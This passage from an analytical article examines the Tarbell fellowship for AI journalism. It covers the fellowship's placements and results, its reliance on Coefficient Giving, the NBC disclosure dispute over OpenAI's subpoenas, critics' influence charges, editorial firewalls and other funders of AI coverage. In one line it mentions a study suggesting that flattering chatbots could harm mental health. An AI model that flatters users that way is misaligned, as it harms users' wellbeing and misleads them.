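Another of Webb's stories had a clearer but more modest result. She found that scammers on Fiverr, the freelance marketplace, were using AI and stolen credentials to impersonate real lawyers. According to The Spark, the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales responded with a series of scam alerts. The newsletter has an interest in promoting the Bureau's success, but the alerts addressed the exact problem she had exposed. A third story, NBC's report on OpenAI's legal threats to its critics, is better known for the company's complaint,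 revealed by Tani, about who paid the reporter.

Both of Webb's results concern existing harms at companies that don't build the most advanced models. Tarbell had told donors that journalists could hold the developers of those models to their voluntary safety commitments, expose their lobbying and recognise early warnings of worse accidents. There is much less evidence that its reporters have changed anything at these developers. This may just be because a regulator can issue a scam alert in days, whereas a single article is unlikely to change how a developer tests its models.

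By September 2025, 42% of those who had finished Tarbell's full-time fellowship had journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed with their hosts at Tarbell's expense or had left journalism. The percentage is probably based on very few people, since Tarbell had made only 25 placements and its largest class had just started. The smallest group that could produce it is 12 people, five of them with such jobs.

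Webb is one of the successes. A year after joining the Bureau, she was a reporter there and had won another fellowship, worth up to $25,000, from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism. The Center's announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), criticised "extinction narratives" and promised to support reporting on AI's current effects. So at least one former fellow has done work that appeals to people who reject the concerns of Tarbell's main donors.

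Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom several fellows have interviewed, has given the most specific praise of their work. He wrote on Manifund that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions. He said they had read the paper they were asking about, probed its limitations and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He added that "better" did not mean they agreed with him.

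Hobbhahn is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research, and his points are specific enough to check. But he was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he runs an AI safety organisation that benefits when journalists take its findings seriously. A comparison of corrections, or a blind review by researchers who disagree about AI risk, would be much stronger evidence.

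Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, was less sure that the results justified the cost, and he worried about Tarbell's rapid growth. He still thought Tarbell had done more than anyone else to improve AI coverage, and he cited Hobbhahn's endorsement as a great sign. His concerns have become more relevant since October 2025, because Tarbell now has far more money to spend and pays its fellows much more.

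Any proper calculation would have to estimate what would have happened without Tarbell. In the review that Manifund reproduces, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether people trying to do this work "even need fellowships", although he thought the small sum per person could help them get established. Tarbell interviews more people than it selects, so it could fairly easily check how many of those who narrowly missed out are covering AI anyway.

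## Who influences the coverage: criticism of the funding and the replies

### The NBC News story

In October 2025 NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow reporting that OpenAI had made legal demands of nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor, so it had indirectly helped to pay for an article about its own dispute with OpenAI.

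The demands were subpoenas that OpenAI issued in its legal battle with Elon Musk. NBC counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them, according to Futurism. Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. Fortune (2025) reported on October 10 that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode, had accused OpenAI of intimidation and of using the Musk case as a pretext.

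OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC quietly added a disclosure, Tani reported that December. He dates the story to both "last month" and October, and Futurism also gives October. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the facts, and declined to comment to Tani. Crosson called it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

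Crosson has a point, but NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. There is no sign that the institute had any say in the story, and its $150,000 was probably about 2% of what Tarbell had received by then. NBC could have spotted the problem fairly easily, because Tarbell publicly names donors who give more than $10,000. The usual note that Tarbell supports a reporter would not have been enough, since few readers know who funds Tarbell. NBC eventually disclosed both Tarbell's support for the reporter and the institute's funding of Tarbell.

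The firewall makes this kind of mistake more likely. Tarbell knows its donors best, but it says its staff never see funded stories before publication. An editor at the host newsroom sees the story but may not think to check every group in it against Tarbell's donor list.

### The charges against Tarbell

The Washington Examiner published its own attack around the time Tani began asking questions. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It also listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy use of data centres. It said many of the fellows' angles were popular with effective altruists who work on AI safety.

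The review is weak evidence because the Examiner gives no counts, doesn't explain how it sorted the articles and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who may write about safety and regulation just as often. The list also fits the theory badly, since plenty of people with no interest in effective altruism worry about cheating and bigotry, and Transformer has criticised the debate over AI's environmental impact. The Examiner adds that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give any newsroom a reason to run them, whoever pays the reporter.

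The Examiner acknowledges a handful of favourable stories. Tarbell's fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. A fair test would compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues who covered AI for the same outlet in the same months, and the people sorting the stories wouldn't see the bylines.

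The complaint about free labour is harder to dismiss. Tani reports that supporters of rapid AI development accuse newsrooms of accepting free workers and tilting their coverage towards an ideology. The first accusation is true, because Tarbell pays the fellows' salaries. The Examiner points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. None of them would discuss it on the record. A named editor's account of turning down a fellow's pitch would be much stronger evidence.

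Tani credits fellows with scoops, and says some of their work has been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thinks editors may want to "think twice" before welcoming reporters paid by a group with an ideological view of such a big story, because trust in the media is at a record low. He asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media for an opinion, but that person had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

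Semafor, where Tani is media editor, had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. It has since had its own disclosure problem. *Semafor Media Editor Acknowledges Jason Miller’s Undisclosed Consulting Work ‘Undermined’ Outlet’s Journalism* (Rumpf, 2026) describes how Tani reported on his employer's hiring of a consultant. This doesn't weaken his advice about Tarbell, which is partly about appearances. A host newsroom can edit a fellow's story well and still lose readers who distrust the funder, because they can't see the editing.

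The Dossier made a cruder attack in 2026, calling Tarbell an "influence operation". The average it gives, $7,600 per story, fits the known range of grants, but that money covers reporting expenses as well as the journalist's pay. The Dossier also says readers have "no way of knowing" that a Democratic donor's foundation paid for a story. This is half right, because the disclosure under Tarbell-funded articles, which The Dossier quotes in its opening, names Tarbell but not the donor, Moskovitz.

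In 2026 critics also began to focus on Anthropic. Crozier (2026) reported for the Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. The Dossier alleges a commercial motive, saying Moskovitz is a major Anthropic shareholder and that the company wants regulation to keep out competitors.

A dispute in November 2026 raised similar suspicions about the New York Times. The paper hired Jasmine Sun on November 17 to write a weekly newsletter on AI. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market debut, the paper published her essay about what the company's employees believe. The paper didn't disclose that she had received $50,000 earlier that year through a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were soon worth more than $55 million. This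 account comes from 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article by the American site ZeroHedge.

Sun had also received money from Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had funded a different story, about data centres, which ran in August and disclosed the grant. Omidyar Network said its resident journalists have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that any investor interfered with the essay. Tarbell played a small part, but the dispute shows a weakness in disclosing grants story by story. A grant can help a journalist's career long after the funded article appears, and readers of later articles won't know about it.

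Critics have understated the figure that best supports their case, the amount Tarbell has received from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier says only that a "significant part" of Tarbell's money comes from the foundation. According to 凤凰网, Fox News put the foundation's total at more than $4.7 million, which matches its first three known grants. The total in Manifund's database is almost five times as large.

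### What a firewall can stop

Abu-Fadel reports that Crosson says Tarbell has two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, told Tani that the foundation has "no involvement in coverage decisions". Kevin Roose said Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Platformer, his co-host Casey Newton's publication. Roose is not a neutral source, since Tarbell is now giving their show $480,000. But The Dossier concedes that it has no memo showing orders to reporters, and neither Tani nor the Examiner cites one.

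The firewalls therefore probably stop donors from ordering, changing or killing stories. The Dossier's better argument is that Tarbell has editorial power before stories are written, because it decides which pitches to fund. Tarbell's staff also have a say in choosing grantees and fellows. If Tarbell has selected reporters who already take AI risk seriously, nobody needs to tell them to.

Priority topics have a similar effect. Tarbell's new fund favours reporting on how AI companies influence politics. That is a good subject, but AI safety donors also try to influence policy. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic Senate offices. A reporter who wanted to follow up that story might reasonably hesitate to ask Tarbell for funding. A Tarbell-funded investigation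 of Coefficient Giving would be better evidence of independence than any statement about firewalls, but Crosson didn't mention one when replying to Tani and the Examiner.

Outside money also affects which subjects a newsroom can afford to cover. When an editor keeps a free AI reporter and loses a salaried courts reporter, readers get more about AI and less about the courts, even though the editor isn't obeying a donor. The hope of more funding may influence coverage too. A fellow who wants a second year, or an outlet whose new investigative team depends on a grant, has a reason not to annoy Tarbell, and Tarbell has the same reason not to annoy Coefficient Giving.

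Research on other foundation-funded journalism suggests that this indirect influence exists. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed people involved in international nonprofit news for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019). They found that foundation money encouraged longer stories on particular themes, outside the daily news agenda, although the foundations did not try to influence content directly. The study covers nonprofit news, whereas most of Tarbell's hosts are commercial outlets, and interviews can't measure how much coverage shifted.

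Tarbell exists to change what newsrooms cover, so it can hardly deny having this kind of influence. One employee, who came to Tarbell from effective altruism, has written about the motives for the work. The employee assumes that AI could cause human extinction, and doubts that humanity can avoid this unless the public is informed and involved. The employee says Tarbell concentrates on old, prestigious outlets because people who disagree about politics still mostly believe those outlets when they report that something happened, and wants to use that trust to do good.

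The same employee insists that Tarbell isn't an advocacy group, that it often funds reporting its staff disagree with and that people who dislike enforced neutrality shouldn't work there. The two halves of this account are compatible as long as Tarbell's staff expect accurate reporting to make readers more concerned about AI. They would conflict if funded reporters kept finding that the risks were exaggerated. Tarbell could then stop funding those reporters without breaching either firewall or interfering with any article.

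Better rules for funders could help with this. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, has produced a free toolkit to help funders anticipate and manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. Tarbell could also let judges with no ties to AI safety award part of its $10 million fund, and accept their choices even when its staff disagree.

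### Transformer and its editor's opinions

The second firewall protects Transformer least, because Tarbell publishes it, whereas a fellow at TIME works for editors whom Tarbell doesn't employ. Transformer says that it is editorially independent of Tarbell and that its funders take no part in choosing, reviewing or influencing its stories.

Transformer is unusually open about its premise that transformative AI might be close and could be dangerous, and it promises a wide range of opinions. Readers can allow for a bias more easily when a publication declares it. But Coefficient Giving doesn't need to influence individual articles if it can fund a publication that already shares its concern about AI.

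Transformer's conflict-of-interest rules bar its staff from owning individual shares in companies it covers, or funds that specialise in AI, though they may hold broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship, and it gives anyone it criticises a chance to respond before publication.

The rules have two gaps. Reporters don't have to disclose friendships, which could matter a lot in a field as small as AI safety. And Transformer promises a disclosure when it reports on its funders or interviews their employees, but not when it covers a company in which a funder's backer has invested. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so under the written rules Transformer could publish an article about Anthropic without mentioning the link.

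Hashim has still criticised Anthropic harshly. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. It would also require the government to go to court to block a dangerous model, and it would override some state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as safe.

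Hashim wrote that the draft read like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns", though he praised its provisions on company security. The article is good evidence against the theory that donors are using Tarbell to protect Anthropic, since a publication with that purpose would be very unlikely to run it. It is much weaker evidence that Tarbell is independent of Coefficient Giving. Hashim complained that Anthropic wanted too little regulation, as AI safety advocates did, and the outside experts he quotes mostly agree with him. An article arguing that the FRONTIER Act itself went too far would be a better test of that independence.

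Critics have also brought up *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026), which argued that Nvidia's chief executive appeared to have misled investors and the public. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on November 23, according to 凤凰网. The article probably had little to do with either decision. The scandal had been in national newspapers for days, and Hashim was unsure that Huang would go. But critics can more easily call a news publication an advocacy project when its editor campaigns for someone's resignation.

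### Other funders of AI journalism

OpenAI also pays for journalism projects. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million to AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, half of it in credits for OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Tarbell's new fund is the same size, but the Lenfest fellows are engineers who build tools for newsrooms, not reporters who cover AI. One built a chatbot that searches the Philadelphia Inquirer's archives, and fellows at two other outlets later adapted it. OpenAI therefore has less influence than Tarbell over who reports on AI.

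The newsrooms may come to depend on OpenAI in other ways. The Inquirer's technology chief said he would much rather use the credits than "my own dime". Lenfest has encouraged all 11 participating newsrooms to apply again, but its chief executive expects no more than half to return. They are therefore competing for money from a company they also have to cover. Coefficient Giving wants to influence AI policy, but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't sell AI to the newsrooms.

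The Pulitzer Center, which objects to extinction narratives, also accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking". But its own fellowship also steers coverage. Its nine fellows will spend ten months investigating data centres and other infrastructure, government use of AI, and surveillance. Each must also write a plan for getting the findings to affected communities and policymakers, which brings the journalism closer to advocacy. Omidyar Network, the Anthropic investor that paid Sun, helps fund the program.

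Journalists can depend less on any one funder by working with several that disagree, as Effie Webb has with Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center. Tarbell would find this much harder while one foundation supplies 89% of its known funding.
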